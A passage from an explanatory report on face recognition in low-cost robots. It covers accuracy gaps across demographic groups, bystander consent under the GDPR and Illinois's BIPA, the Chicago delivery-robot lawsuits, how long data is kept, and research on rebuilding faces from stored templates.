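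One-to-one results do not always predict what happens in a search. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) found that, with good photos and other things equal, African American men should have the lowest rate of false alerts of the groups it compared. An owner would have to test searches on a particular robot, with its own gallery, to know how it performs.

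### What a small or compressed model adds

Many cheap robots run a small neural network, or quantise a larger one to fit the board. *Compressed Models Decompress Race Biases* (Neto, Caldeira and colleagues, 2023) measured how both choices affect accuracy for four groups. It tested publicly available models on deciding whether two photos show the same person. The table compares the smallest model, MobileFaceNet, with the largest, ResNet-100. In every row, accuracy was highest for Caucasian faces and lowest for Asian faces. The last column is the error rate for Asian faces divided by the rate for Caucasian faces.

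| Model | Bits per number | Caucasian | Asian | Gap, in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-100 | 32 (uncompressed) | 99.65% | 98.50% | 1.15 | 4.29 |
| ResNet-100 | 8 | 99.57% | 98.15% | 1.42 | 4.30 |
| ResNet-100 | 6 | 95.27% | 90.32% | 4.95 | 2.05 |
| MobileFaceNet | 32 (uncompressed) | 95.18% | 89.93% | 5.25 | 2.09 |
| MobileFaceNet | 8 | 95.32% | 89.27% | 6.05 | 2.29 |
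| MobileFaceNet | 6 | 90.05% | 82.88% | 7.17 | 1.72 |

Using the small model increases errors much more than moderate compression does. Uncompressed MobileFaceNet gets one in ten Asian pairs wrong, compared with one in 67 for ResNet-100. Going from 32 bits to 8 changes accuracy by less than a percentage point for either group, and some of those changes may be due to chance. Going down to 6 bits lowers accuracy by several percentage points for every group. An owner whose board can run the 8-bit ResNet-100 would get better results for every group than with uncompressed MobileFaceNet.

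These accuracy figures combine false matches with false non-matches, so they cannot show whether a robot would wrongly flag more Asian passers-by or fail to recognise more of them.

### Why the gap and the ratio disagree

ResNet-100 gets 0.35% of Caucasian pairs and 1.5% of Asian pairs wrong, while MobileFaceNet's error rates are 4.82% and 10.07%. Replacing ResNet-100 with MobileFaceNet therefore widens the gap between the two rates from 1.15 to 5.25 percentage points, which looks less fair, but lowers their ratio from 4.29 to 2.09, which looks fairer. ResNet-100 has the higher ratio despite its smaller gap because its error rate for Caucasian pairs is so low.

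Compressing MobileFaceNet to 6 bits has a similar effect. It adds about seven points to the error rate for Asian faces and five to the rate for Caucasian faces. The Caucasian rate started lower, so it doubles while the Asian rate rises by 70%. The ratio between the two rates therefore falls, even though the software makes more mistakes for both groups. Random guessing would give a ratio of 1 because it would be wrong equally often for each group.

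The ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's also fails for very good algorithms. Paravision's had no false matches in its best group, so its ratio is infinite, even though its false match rate for the worst group is lower than any other algorithm's. NIST therefore publishes several measures. One divides the worst rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* rates). According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the 2022 results on this measure were nearly all between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but ranged from about 6 to over 300 for false matches.

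Corsight, one of the companies in that test, announced that its false match rate was equal for Black and white men and women. But the announcement covered only those four groups, and on NIST's measure, Corsight's highest false match rate for any group was 20.63 times the geometric mean across groups.

Another measure, the Gini coefficient, is the average difference between groups divided by the average rate, and 0 means all groups have the same rate. Paravision notes that the algorithm with the lowest Gini has much higher overall error rates than Paravision's own algorithm. Paravision has an interest in saying so, but it is right that an algorithm can have a low Gini by being bad for everyone. For somebody choosing software for a robot, the worst-off group's error rate is more useful than any of these summaries.

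### Can better training data close the gap?

Quantisation uses sample images to adjust the model to its shorter numbers, and the choice of images affects the accuracy gap between groups. Neto and colleagues tried real photos and about half a million computer-generated faces. The generated faces usually made accuracy more even across the four groups. The largest improvement was in a mid-sized model trained on equal numbers of people from each group. Compressing it to 6 bits cut its accuracy on African faces from 93.37% to 82.80% with its own training photos, but only to 91.13% with generated faces.

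The team could not explain why this worked. The generated set was not balanced, since a classifier labelled about six in ten of its faces as Caucasian. The method failed on an 8-bit version of a model called ResNet-50, whose accuracy became less even. The team calls the results preliminary and did not check whether generated faces help or harm women.

Balancing the racial mix of training photos can narrow the accuracy gap between groups without closing it. In *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022) trained the same network on 16 mixtures of faces. Leaving out African faces cut accuracy on them from 94.85% to 83.05%. But with equal numbers of people from all four racial groups, the network still scored 96.97% on Caucasian faces and 94.37% on Asian ones.

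Kolla and Savadamuthu also trained the model on a much larger collection that was 76% Caucasian, and the scores rose to 99.02% and 96.42%. The gap was 2.6 points both times, but the ratio of errors rose from 1.9 to 3.7. They conclude that smaller differences in accuracy do not by themselves make a model less biased. The larger collection still gave better results for every group, so a builder choosing between the two would have good reason to use it.

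### When small errors are small enough

The face recognition industry replies that good software has tiny error rates for every group. The Security Industry Association emphasises that NIST's 2019 report found "undetectable" differences in false alerts for some of the most accurate search algorithms, and says that error rates for one-to-one checks were generally below 1%. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that false match rates are often more than 100 times higher for the worst-off group than for the best-off, but that the absolute difference is often under 1%. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, called the disparities in the NIST report "significant, not minor".

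Which view is right depends largely on the size of the gallery. The association cites an algorithm whose false match rate was 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. It also argues that small galleries limit false matches, such as a gallery of two dozen people authorised to enter a building. If all 24 are Black women, another Black woman has about a 2.4% chance of a false match, compared with 0.24% for a white man checked against 24 other white men. Most owners could accept either figure. With 1,000 people in the gallery, however, the chances rise to 63% and about 10%.

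The reply also assumes a good algorithm. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong*, which takes the industry's side, says the best algorithms in the 2019 test had false non-match rates under 1% for Black women and white men, while the worst had rates as high as 99%. A robot running a free small model may have a small gallery, but it lacks a top algorithm and NIST's portraits. MobileFaceNet's 10% error rate for Asian faces is far from tiny. The reply applies better when a robot has clear pictures, a leading algorithm and a gallery of a few dozen people.

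NIST suggests setting the threshold for whichever group has the most false alerts. That would protect that group but would cause more false non-matches for everybody. It also requires many labelled photos from each group, which a hobbyist is unlikely to have.

### Children, older people and people with disabilities

Grother's team found more false matches among children and older people than among middle-aged adults, with the largest effects in the youngest and oldest. The youngest group in NIST's current charts for one-to-one comparisons is aged 12 to 20, so the charts include no figures for small children.

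Age is a particular problem for robots in schools, like the one that takes attendance, because everyone in the gallery is about the same age. Suppose a class consists of 30 Kenyan girls and the software has the Innovatrics false match rate of 1 in 200. A girl from another class would have a 14% chance of being wrongly matched to someone in it. NIST also found a significant number of false matches between boys and girls aged 12 to 20, so a mixed class would not entirely avoid the problem. In a home, the gallery may include siblings, who look more alike than most children.

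Older women often have the highest rate of false matches, as NIST (2019) noted and Paravision's list still shows. Older people can also be harder to recognise from an old photo; Verihubs lists long-term ageing and acute injury among the causes of false non-matches. An owner can easily take new photos of a household every year or so, but not of everyone on a watchlist.

NIST's table doesn't break down error rates by disability, so it has none for wheelchair users or people with facial differences. Camera height gives some idea of what to expect, because it affects the angle at which the camera sees a face. If a wheelchair user's face is 1.2 metres above the floor, a camera on a 1.6-metre mast looks down at it at about 11 degrees from two metres away. For a child whose face is at one metre, the angle is about 17 degrees. Both are outside Grother's 5-degree limit, although the same mast would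 suit a standing adult. A toy-sized robot looks up at the wheelchair user at about 27 degrees and at the standing adult at about 35, so its view of the wheelchair user is slightly less bad.

People whose heads lean more than 8 degrees to one side because of a muscle condition also always fall outside Grother's limits. At a door, they can try again or ask a guard for help, but a robot that fails to recognise an employee in a corridor may report an intruder.

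### If the errors were equal

One group can get more false alerts than another even if the false match rate is the same for both. In NIST's formulas, each group's number of false alerts also depends on how often the system searches for its members and how many of them are in the gallery. If an owner sends a robot mainly through one neighbourhood, the people who live there will get most of the false alerts.

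The main objection to surveillance would remain even if the software made no errors. People who don't want a robot to record who visits a clinic or attends a political meeting object to its correct matches, and more accurate software makes that record more complete. NIST points out that a false non-match can benefit the person the search misses. Lowering a group's false non-match rate therefore makes its members easier to track, even if it only makes the rate equal to other groups'. For example, software that recognises women as reliably as men does not help a woman whose former partner has enrolled her face in his robot.

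Accuracy still matters to people who accept the robot. An employee who has agreed to face recognition at work can reasonably demand that the robot not report her as an intruder more often than it reports her colleagues. But her complaint is about how well the face recognition works, and most people who walk past a robot haven't agreed to face recognition in the first place.

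## Can people near the robot consent to being scanned?

A robot that runs face recognition on everyone it meets will rarely have valid consent from bystanders, meaning people it films who are neither its owner nor enrolled users. Consent makes it acceptable to do something to a person that would otherwise wrong them, such as operating on them. It is valid only if the person knows what they are agreeing to, has a real choice and can change their mind later. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes all three conditions.

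An employee who poses for enrolment photos can be well informed, because somebody can explain the system first. A passer-by sees only a small vehicle with a camera and may not be able to tell whether it recognises faces or only films, so a person who notices it and keeps walking has not agreed to recognition.

People have a real choice about being scanned if they can easily refuse. Someone who dislikes a fixed camera can take another route, but a robot comes to them. A Raspberry Pi 4 takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to find and identify a face, so people usually turn away too late to avoid it.

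Strangers would find it hard to withdraw consent, because they would first have to find out who owns the robot. Withdrawal can fail for enrolled people too. On vinay y.n's robot, a script computes a template from every photo in a folder. An owner who deletes somebody's template but leaves the photos in the folder will enrol that person again the next time the script runs.

### Scanning people to find out whether they agreed

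Even if an owner wants the robot to recognise only people who have consented, it has to scan everyone who comes into view, including people who refused. Face recognition can pick out those who consented only by computing a template of each new face and comparing it with the gallery.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has considered this problem for fixed cameras. Its *Video devices & data protection* (2026) gives the example of a hotel that uses face recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed, but the EDPB says the hotel needs consent from every guest it scans. If each of 50 guests independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 8%.

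One objection is that the other guests stay anonymous because, as the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch points out, the hotel has no stored template that could identify them. The computer could also delete each new template within a second. A US appeals court accepted a similar argument in Zellmer v. Meta (2024), which concerned face data that Facebook briefly computed for people without accounts. The court held that the data could not identify them and so fell outside the Illinois biometric privacy law.

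The objection is weaker for a robot that guards a building. The factory robot emails a photo to the control room when it finds no match, so it does more with images of people who never enrolled than with images of employees. Many bystanders would object to a watchlist robot comparing their faces with its list at all, even if it deletes the template afterwards.

A builder can avoid the problem by having the robot ask people before it tries to recognize them. Face detection needs no template, so the robot could detect a person, stop, and run recognition only if they press a button or show a badge. This would suit a robot that greets regular visitors, but it would be useless for finding intruders or people on a watchlist, because they would not opt in.

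According to the EDPB guidelines that datenrecht.ch quotes, a system that stores templates to recognise returning visitors processes biometric data, even if it never learns who they are. A robot that labels somebody "Visitor 7" and recognises them the next day therefore needs the same justification as one that uses their name. Under the same guidelines, a shop camera that only estimates age or sex does not process biometric data.

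### Signs, lights, spoken notices and opt-out lists

The EDPB recommends a warning sign at eye level that people see before they enter the monitored area. The sign should state the purpose of the filming, the owner's identity, people's rights and where to find more details. A factory can put the sign at its gate, but a robot on a pavement has to carry it because the monitored area moves with the robot. A 20-word notice takes about five seconds to read, during which a person walks seven metres. Someone who reads the sign and keeps walking has been informed but has not given explicit consent.

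Lights are quicker to understand but easier to miss. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* that many bystanders never notice the recording lights on smart glasses, which have a built-in camera. People would probably notice a robot more often, but a red light does not show whether the robot is recognising faces, and a hobbyist can leave the light out or cover it with tape.

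The EDPB wants warnings on smart glasses to be hard to ignore, even in public spaces, and says manufacturers cannot pass their own legal duties on to users. A home-built robot has no separate manufacturer, so any warning would probably have to come from its owner.

Spoken notices reach blind people and people looking elsewhere, but not deaf people or those who don't speak the language. The factory robot's motion sensor has a range of about seven metres, so someone walking towards it has only five seconds to hear a notice and answer. The builder would have to reprogram the robot to speak before it turns on the camera. If three people walk together and one refuses, the robot can't film the other two without risking filming the third.

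An opt-out list has the same flaw as a list of people who agreed. To exclude someone who refused, the robot must store a template of their face and compare every passer-by with it. If the software fails to recognise a listed person 10% of the time, and the encounters are independent, that person has a 65% chance of at least one unwanted scan in ten encounters. A looser threshold would protect them better but match more strangers to the list. With 40 people on the list and a false match rate of 1% per comparison, about a third of everyone else, intruders included, would be treated as having opted out.

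### When refusing is costly

The factory robot makes it hard for employees to refuse enrolment. It treats anyone without a stored template as unknown, so an employee who declines and meets the robot five times a day would cause five alerts a day, each with a photo. To give employees a free choice, an employer would have to offer another way to show who belongs there, such as a badge the robot can read. Even then, some employees might agree only because they fear for their jobs.

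Employers sometimes fail even to inform staff properly. Europrivacy (2026), which reposts regulators' announcements, describes a €39,000 fine against the Italian security company La Patria, partly for failing to tell employees properly how it used location data from its vehicles. A patrol robot can collect similar data, because each time it recognises an employee's face, it shows where that person was and when.

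Pupils scanned by the school robot that takes attendance have even less power to refuse. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined a municipality for testing face recognition in one school. The test used a fixed camera to take attendance, which a teacher could have done by calling out names. The families had consented, but the authority held that the consent was invalid because of the imbalance of power between pupils and the school.

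A tenant whose landlord runs a patrol robot in the corridor can't avoid it without staying away from home. A lease clause consenting to face scans would be weak evidence that the tenant agreed freely if flats are scarce, and it would not cover the tenant's visitors.

Consent is easier to get from guests in a private home, because the owner knows who is coming, can explain the robot beforehand and can shut it in another room. Refusing is more awkward for a guest who learns about the robot halfway through dinner, and a cleaner or babysitter may worry that refusing will lose them work.

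### What European law requires

Under the GDPR, consent is only one of several grounds for filming people. The EDPB expects most private organisations to rely on legitimate interest, which involves a three-part test:

- The owner must have a real and current reason for filming, such as recent break-ins.
- Filming must be necessary, so it fails the test if a less intrusive measure would work.
- The interests and rights of the people filmed must not outweigh the owner's interest.

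The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) regards consent as a legal basis for filming people only in exceptional cases, because a camera usually films many people at once and all of them would have to agree. Public bodies can rely on their official tasks instead, and police work under separate rules that do not depend on consent.

Face recognition needs a further justification. The GDPR treats biometric data used to identify people as sensitive and prohibits its use unless an exception applies. The EDPB says that in practice this often means explicit consent. Few private owners could rely on the other exceptions, such as a law that permits the use for a substantial public interest. A shop with a burglary problem may be able to film its aisles without asking customers, but the burglaries alone would not justify comparing their faces with a watchlist.

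EU governments back changes to some of these rules that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a ground for training AI models and remove people's unconditional right to object, according to *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026). Robot companies could also benefit if they train models on street footage. Soares also reports that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a common EU position on smart glasses, citing face recognition and gaps in the protection of bystanders.

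The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity. The limits of this household exemption come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), which concerned a Czech homeowner who installed a fixed camera under his eaves after attackers repeatedly broke his windows. The camera recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. Within two days it filmed another attack, and the police used the recording to identify two suspects. One of them challenged the camera's legality, and the Czech data protection office found that Ryneš had broken the law by filming people without their consent and not informing them.

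The court ruled that the exemption did not cover his camera. It reasoned that data protection law protects a fundamental right to privacy, so exceptions must go no further than strictly necessary. It also reasoned that the exemption covers only "purely" personal or household activity, and a camera that films even part of a public space points outwards from the owner's private setting.

That did not make Ryneš's recording unlawful in itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in a press release, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014), that national judges could take into account his interest in protecting his family. They could also excuse an owner from informing people where doing so was impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The case concerned the directive that the GDPR later replaced, but the EDPB still applies the same limit.

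DIGITALEUROPE (2019), a trade association for technology companies, urged the EDPB to interpret the household exemption more broadly and to recognise more clearly that protecting property is a legitimate interest. Someone in Ryneš's position has a good case for a camera, but the ruling already allows for that interest. A broader exemption would have left people on the footpath without GDPR rights against the owner.

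### A home robot that also films the pavement

A home robot might have two parents' faces enrolled and patrol the house every hour. Its camera can see the pavement through the front window, and the parents sometimes send it down the drive.

The robot's recordings of the family inside the house probably fall under the household exemption. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2019), a consultation draft that a final version has since replaced, gives the example of a family that films its own fenced garden. For other people in the home, the draft's factors are whether the owner knows them personally, whether the scale of filming suggests professional activity, and how badly the filming could affect them. Filming a dinner guest is more likely to be exempt than filming a lodger every day.

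The pavement is harder to classify. The EDPB draft exempts a tourist who films a holiday and shows the footage only to friends and family, even if strangers appear in it. The parents could argue that their robot also films the street only briefly. But it returns to the window every hour for security and saves the footage, which makes it much more like Ryneš's camera than the tourist's. Judging by what the EDPB says about smart glasses, they would also lose the exemption if they posted the clips publicly.

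If the GDPR applies, the parents might justify filming a narrow strip outside the door after repeated vandalism. The vandalism would not justify recognising the faces of passers-by, which would require explicit consent from each person. The simplest solution is to turn off recognition and recording whenever the camera can see the street. The 2019 draft suggests blocking out irrelevant areas of the picture, which is easy with a fixed camera. On a robot, the blocked area has to move as the view changes, and an error in the robot's estimate of its position could expose the pavement.

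The result would be similar in Illinois under the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). As Oberoi explains in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face*, BIPA requires companies to give written notice of why and for how long they collect scans of face or hand geometry, and to get written consent. BIPA has no general household exemption, and its definition of a private entity includes individuals. The parents could sign forms for themselves and ask guests to do so, but they could hardly get signed forms from everyone on the pavement before the robot scanned their faces.

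### The Chicago delivery robot lawsuits

Two proposed class actions filed in Cook County, Illinois, on 9 October 2026 may show how BIPA applies to robots that film strangers. Mitchell Breidinger sued Coco Robotics and Barry Schain sued Serve Robotics, both over food delivery robots in Chicago.

The complaints allege that the robots' cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, capture three-dimensional measurements of customers' faces and hands as they collect their orders. Oberoi also reports allegations that the robots scan people on pavements, that Coco shares data with OpenAI to train AI, and that Serve licenses video and lidar data to others for the same purpose. The plaintiffs seek $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

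Breidinger alleges in his complaint that he stood about a metre from the sensors while entering a PIN, and that a remote pilot was watching the live video, according to Tech Times UK's *Food Delivery Robots Accused of Scanning Faces and Hands* (2026). Both men say they had not requested delivery by robot, TechRadar's *'Sidewalk surveillance'* reports. If so, they learned a robot was involved only after ordering, when refusing might have meant giving up their food.

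Both companies deny the allegations. Coco says it has not collected biometric data in Chicago and so has never shared any. Serve says its robots use cameras and sensors to navigate safely and that its systems are not designed to identify people. Neither company bases its denial on customer consent.

The court must decide whether the robots measured the geometry of anyone's face or hands. The answer may depend on how far away the person was. If a lidar took one measurement every 0.4 degrees, the points would be about 7 millimetres apart on a face one metre away, with about 23 points across its width. At five metres they would be 35 millimetres apart, with only four or five across the face. The real sensors may be finer or coarser, but on these figures the allegation about customers is more plausible than the one about passers-by.

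The court may also have to decide whether measurements count as biometric identifiers if the companies never use them to identify anyone. BIPA covers scans of face and hand geometry but excludes photographs. The plaintiffs argue that the companies could turn the measurements into a faceprint and link them to names, addresses and orders. The companies can answer, as Meta did, that the data does not identify anyone. That argument is stronger when the data comes from passers-by, whose names a delivery company usually doesn't have.

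According to Retail Customer Experience (2025), a lawsuit against Home Depot alleges that a Chicago shop was scanning a customer's face without consent. The customer had seen a green box around his face on a self-checkout screen. The box shows that software detected a face, but not that it computed a template.

If the delivery companies later argue that customers consented through DoorDash or Uber Eats, the court would have to examine what those customers agreed to. European regulators have already refused to let one company rely on invalid consent collected by another. According to Europrivacy, Norway's regulator fined the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million in October 2026. Xandr had relied on consent collected by the dating app Grindr, and the regulator held that each company responsible for the data must check for itself that the consent is valid.

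Tech Times UK reported on 23 October that no court had yet tested the Chicago claims, and no ruling appears to have been reported since.

Some residents are trying to refuse the robots collectively. Popular Science reports that more than 3,600 people have signed a petition for a citywide ban, and that one city council member has temporarily banned both companies from his ward. Their complaints are mainly about safety. Chicago has about 100 of the robots, and the city's pilot programme will end in May 2027 unless the council acts, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. The council could vote to keep the robots off the streets, but voting to allow them would not replace the written consent that BIPA requires from each person.

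### Is there any privacy on a pavement?

Some people would say that nobody needs to consent to a camera on a public street, and that a robot that recognises faces only automates what people already do. Anyone who walks down a street knows that strangers can see them, and a shopkeeper doesn't need permission to recognise a customer. In many countries, people may also photograph a street without asking everyone in the picture.

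People who go out in public arguably consent to being seen, but being identified and recorded is different. Most people on a street cannot name the strangers they see and soon forget them. A robot that passes 2,000 people a day and has a watchlist of 1,000 makes two million comparisons a day, and it can save the time and place of every match. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information is shared according to the norms of the setting where people revealed it. By that standard, letting a neighbour see you enter a clinic does not mean accepting a searchable record of your visits.

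European law also protects people in public. The court treated images of people on the public footpath outside Ryneš's house as personal data, and his camera fell under data protection law because it filmed a public space.

Regulators also see moving cameras as a threat to privacy in public, although their warnings concern smart glasses, not robots. In *Smart glasses*, France's data protection authority, CNIL, describes a shift from fixed, regulated cameras that people can identify to mobile ones that are almost invisible. It adds that the glasses are so cheap that they could fill streets, shops and homes with sensors. A home-built robot is easier to spot than a pair of glasses, but it too is cheap and mobile.

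The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) warns that people who think somebody may be filming them could become less spontaneous and change how they behave, though it doesn't measure this effect. A sociologist's interview study, commissioned by the EDPB and published alongside the statement, found that some people already use the glasses to watch others and gather evidence against them. The EDPB also reports that differences in people's ability to use the glasses create an imbalance of power between wearers and the people they record. A robot's owner could have a similar advantage over a neighbour.

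The case for not requiring consent is strongest when a robot uses its camera only to steer and saves nothing. It weakens once the owner keeps the footage, because face recognition also works on saved images. An owner could film a street on Monday and search the recording for a particular face on Friday. A passer-by who saw the robot and did not mind being filmed would have no chance to refuse that search.

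## What does the robot keep, for how long, and who can see it?

A cheap robot can keep more than video. *Lightweight, privacy-compliant motion detection system for constrained devices* (Shaju, Shifa and Asghar, 2025) describes a fixed camera built on a small robotics board. It stores enrolment photos taken from several angles, a file of templates, a video clip of every movement, and the date, time and length of each clip. It records people whether or not it recognises them. The software in *Development of Surveillance Robot Based on Face Recognition* can also log encounters with known and unknown people.

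Robots that navigate on their own store a floor plan too. Amazon's Astro robot makes a map of the home, which Amazon keeps in the cloud. Subscribers can also have Astro save a ten-second, 360-degree video of each room it patrols.

Video takes up the most space, so the owner eventually has to delete some when the memory card fills up. Templates and logs are so small that the owner may never need to delete them. At four bytes per number, a 128-number template takes 512 bytes, so a million faces fit in about half a gigabyte. A log that stores 100 bytes for each of 2,000 passers-by a day grows by 73 megabytes a year.

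### A week of sightings

Suppose a robot patrols a block of flats. Dana, a resident, has enrolled, and the software gives a number to each face it cannot match. This invented log shows every sighting of Dana and one visitor over one week.

| Day | Time | Place | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 07:52 | Lobby | Dana |
| Monday | 18:34 | Lobby | Dana |
| Tuesday | 07:49 | Lobby | Dana |
| Tuesday | 18:40 | Lobby | Dana |
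| Wednesday | 11:15 | Lobby | Dana |
| Wednesday | 12:50 | Lobby | Dana |
| Thursday | 19:05 | Third floor | Unknown 31 |
| Friday | 07:51 | Lobby | Dana, Unknown 31 |

Each entry reveals little by itself, but together they describe Dana's week. She seems to leave for work just before eight and return after half past six, which would be useful to a burglar. On Wednesday she stayed home in the morning and then went out for an hour and a half. A visitor came on Thursday evening and left with her the next morning. Neither appears at the weekend, so her flat may have been empty then.

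Recording a visitor under a number instead of a name gives him little protection. If he tells the owner his name a month later and the owner types it in, the name applies to all his earlier entries too. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that times and places together can identify someone even without a name.

The owner of a home camera from Ring, an Amazon company, can already pick a person and see every saved video of them, according to Ring's *Familiar Faces*. Blink's *AI Feature* describes the same kind of filter. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* explains that all the Nest cameras in a home share one set of faces, so a new camera can recognise people the others have already learned.

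A log can also be wrong. A false match puts Dana's name on somebody else's visit, and the entry looks the same as a correct one. If the owner deletes the video after a month but keeps the log, nobody can check who was in the lobby.

### Where one photo goes

When a delivery driver walks into the factory and the robot finds no match for his face, it emails his photo to the control room. The robot's memory card may hold the original, and the email leaves copies in the sending account's sent folder and the control room's inbox. A guard's phone may download the email, and a nightly backup may copy the guard's computer. Anyone watching the robot's web page can take a screenshot.

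One photo can easily become five or six copies, some of them on the servers of an email or backup company. Wiping the memory card leaves the other copies untouched. Even on the card, deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, and recovery software can often restore the photo until new data overwrites it.

The robot's published design has no deletion date for any of these copies. This is common in home-built systems because a computer keeps a file until a person or program removes it. A builder can easily miss the omission because, unlike a failure to save photos, it doesn't break anything. If the robot wrongly reports four employees a day, the inbox will hold about 1,000 photos of them after 250 working days.

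Shaju and colleagues list storage limitation among the GDPR's principles, but their system has no deletion schedule either. It saves video only when something moves, which reduces footage of empty rooms and cuts storage from about 4.1 gigabytes a day to 0.75. But if the board's 128 gigabytes held only video, they would fill in about 170 days instead of 31, so old recordings of people could last more than five times as long.

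Some products overwrite old footage automatically. According to SwitchBot's *Privacy Policy for AI+ Video Data*, the company's home hub records over the oldest video when its memory card is full. An owner who buys a card with twice the capacity doubles the retention period, perhaps without realising it.

A builder can schedule a command that deletes files older than a week. The email accounts and backups need rules of their own.

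### What manufacturers promise

Commercial products usually come with written retention rules. The table draws on Ring's and Amazon's pages and four other documents: Knightscope's *Privacy Policy*, which covers patrol robots; Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, updated in January 2026; Enabot's *EBO HOME Robot Privacy Policy*, for a small home robot; and Ring's *Adjusting your video storage time*. The companies reported these retention periods themselves, and Amazon's and Enabot's pages are undated.

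| Device | Data | How long the company says it keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Knightscope patrol robot | Raw video on the robot | Up to 30 days |
| Knightscope patrol robot | Clips of alerts | The life of the customer's contract |
| Spot robot dog | Logs sent to the maker, which may include images | Six months, or longer if still needed |
| Spot robot dog | Inspection images in the maker's cloud | While the account is active, plus up to 10 days |
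| Astro home robot | Face photos and template | Until it has not recognised the person for 18 months |
| EBO home robot | Face data on the robot | As long as "necessary" |
| Ring home camera | Video | 30 or 60 days by default in the US, 180 at most |
| Ring home camera | A face nobody has named | Until 30 days pass without recognition |
| Ring home camera | All saved faces | Until 180 days pass without recognising anyone |

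Several of these periods restart whenever the camera sees somebody. A postal worker who comes every week never reaches Ring's 30-day limit, so the camera can keep an unnamed profile of her for years. Ring deletes named profiles automatically only when the owner's cameras have recognised nobody at all for 180 days, so a babysitter's profile could stay for years after she left the job, unless the owner removes it. Energize Lab, which makes companion robots, keeps a user's face template until the user deletes it or closes the account.

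Copies of a video can remain after the company deletes it. Ring warns that a video shared through a link may remain available after the owner deletes the original. Owners can also download videos and keep them indefinitely.

An often-repeated claim is that Knightscope's robots keep data for two weeks. It appears in *What the Watchbot Sees*, an article summarising documents that the technology site OneZero obtained about a robot the Californian city of Huntington Park agreed to lease in November 2018. Police could view the robot's data through an app during the two weeks or download it for their own use.

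That may well have been true of the 2018 robot, but under Knightscope's current policy, raw video stays on the robot for up to 30 days, and an alert clip from the first week of a three-year contract could be kept for almost three years. Neither limit applies to footage that police have downloaded.

Knightscope says on its website that it stores no personally identifiable data on its "security robot servers". However, its privacy policy lists footage, number plates and device identifiers among the data it collects. The company may define servers or identifiable data narrowly, but a person in the footage can still be recognisable.

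### Turning a template back into a face

Software can use a template to link records, even though the template may seem anonymous because nobody can see a face in its 128 numbers. If two shops' robots run the same model, their owners can compare galleries and find out who visits both, without exchanging any photos. A template is unlike a password because, as *DiffMI* (2025) points out, people cannot replace the face it describes.

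Software can even rebuild a face from its template. In *LBFTI*, Shen, Gan and Xia (2026) assume that an attacker has stolen a template and can submit photos to the same recognition system. The attacker runs many public photos through the system, records the template for each, and trains a neural network to turn templates back into photos. The team trained theirs on 70,000 faces. The network generates the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth separately, adds the skin, and combines them into a full picture.

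In the team's best test, about 95% of the rebuilt faces matched a different photo of the same person, at a false match rate of 0.1%. On a harder set of photos, with large differences in age, lighting and pose, the share fell to 33%. At that rate, someone who stole the templates of 40 employees could still make usable pictures of about 13.

These figures show that software accepts the pictures. The evidence that people would recognise the faces is weaker. In a survey, 85% of participants judged the team's pictures closer to the originals than those made by older methods, but that result does not show how often a friend or colleague would recognise the person.

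In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026), Han, Li and Denzler produced a realistic portrait from a face template in under three seconds on a powerful graphics card. Their method first translates a template from one recognition model into the format of another, so switching models after a leak does not make the stolen templates harmless. When they used less than 30% of a template's numbers, about a third of the rebuilt faces still passed a recognition check.

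Poor pictures offer some protection. On average, four recognition systems accepted 84% of the faces that Han and colleagues reconstructed from templates of high-resolution photos, but 63% when the photos were 112 by 112 pixels. The faces a robot films are often smaller and more blurred, so its templates would probably produce worse reconstructions. Neither team tested templates from a cheap robot.

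Eigenface templates, which Tyagi and Gaur's drone uses, need no neural network to reverse. Someone who has the average face μ and the main directions *U* in which faces differ can approximately recover a picture from its template *z* with one line of arithmetic:

*x̂* = μ + *Uz*

The result *x̂* is a rough version of the original picture, without the details that the template left out.

A thief who steals a home-built robot may not need to reconstruct faces from the templates, because the enrolment photos are often on the same memory card. Reconstruction matters more when an owner has deleted the photos and assumes that the templates are safe. Some laws encourage keeping templates instead of photos. Shen and colleagues quote a Chinese rule, in force since June 2025, that generally forbids storing raw face images without separate consent and requires systems to use extracted features instead.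 A template reveals less at a glance than a photo, but it still needs protection.

### How long the law allows

The GDPR's storage limitation principle lets owners keep data that identifies people only as long as its purpose requires, but it doesn't set a number of days. The EDPB's guidelines on video say that a few days should be enough for most purposes, such as detecting vandalism, and that keeping footage beyond 72 hours needs a stronger justification. An employer whose guards review every alert the next morning would find it hard to justify keeping a year of photos in an inbox.

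BIPA, the Illinois law, requires a company that holds face templates to publish a retention policy, as the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas notes. The company must destroy a template when it has served its original purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

Three years is therefore the outer limit. A template computed only to check whether the delivery driver is on the staff has served its purpose within a second. An employee's template has served its purpose by the time she leaves the job. A rule like Energize Lab's could break the three-year limit if a user in Illinois stopped using the robot but never closed the account.

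### Staff, contractors and AI training

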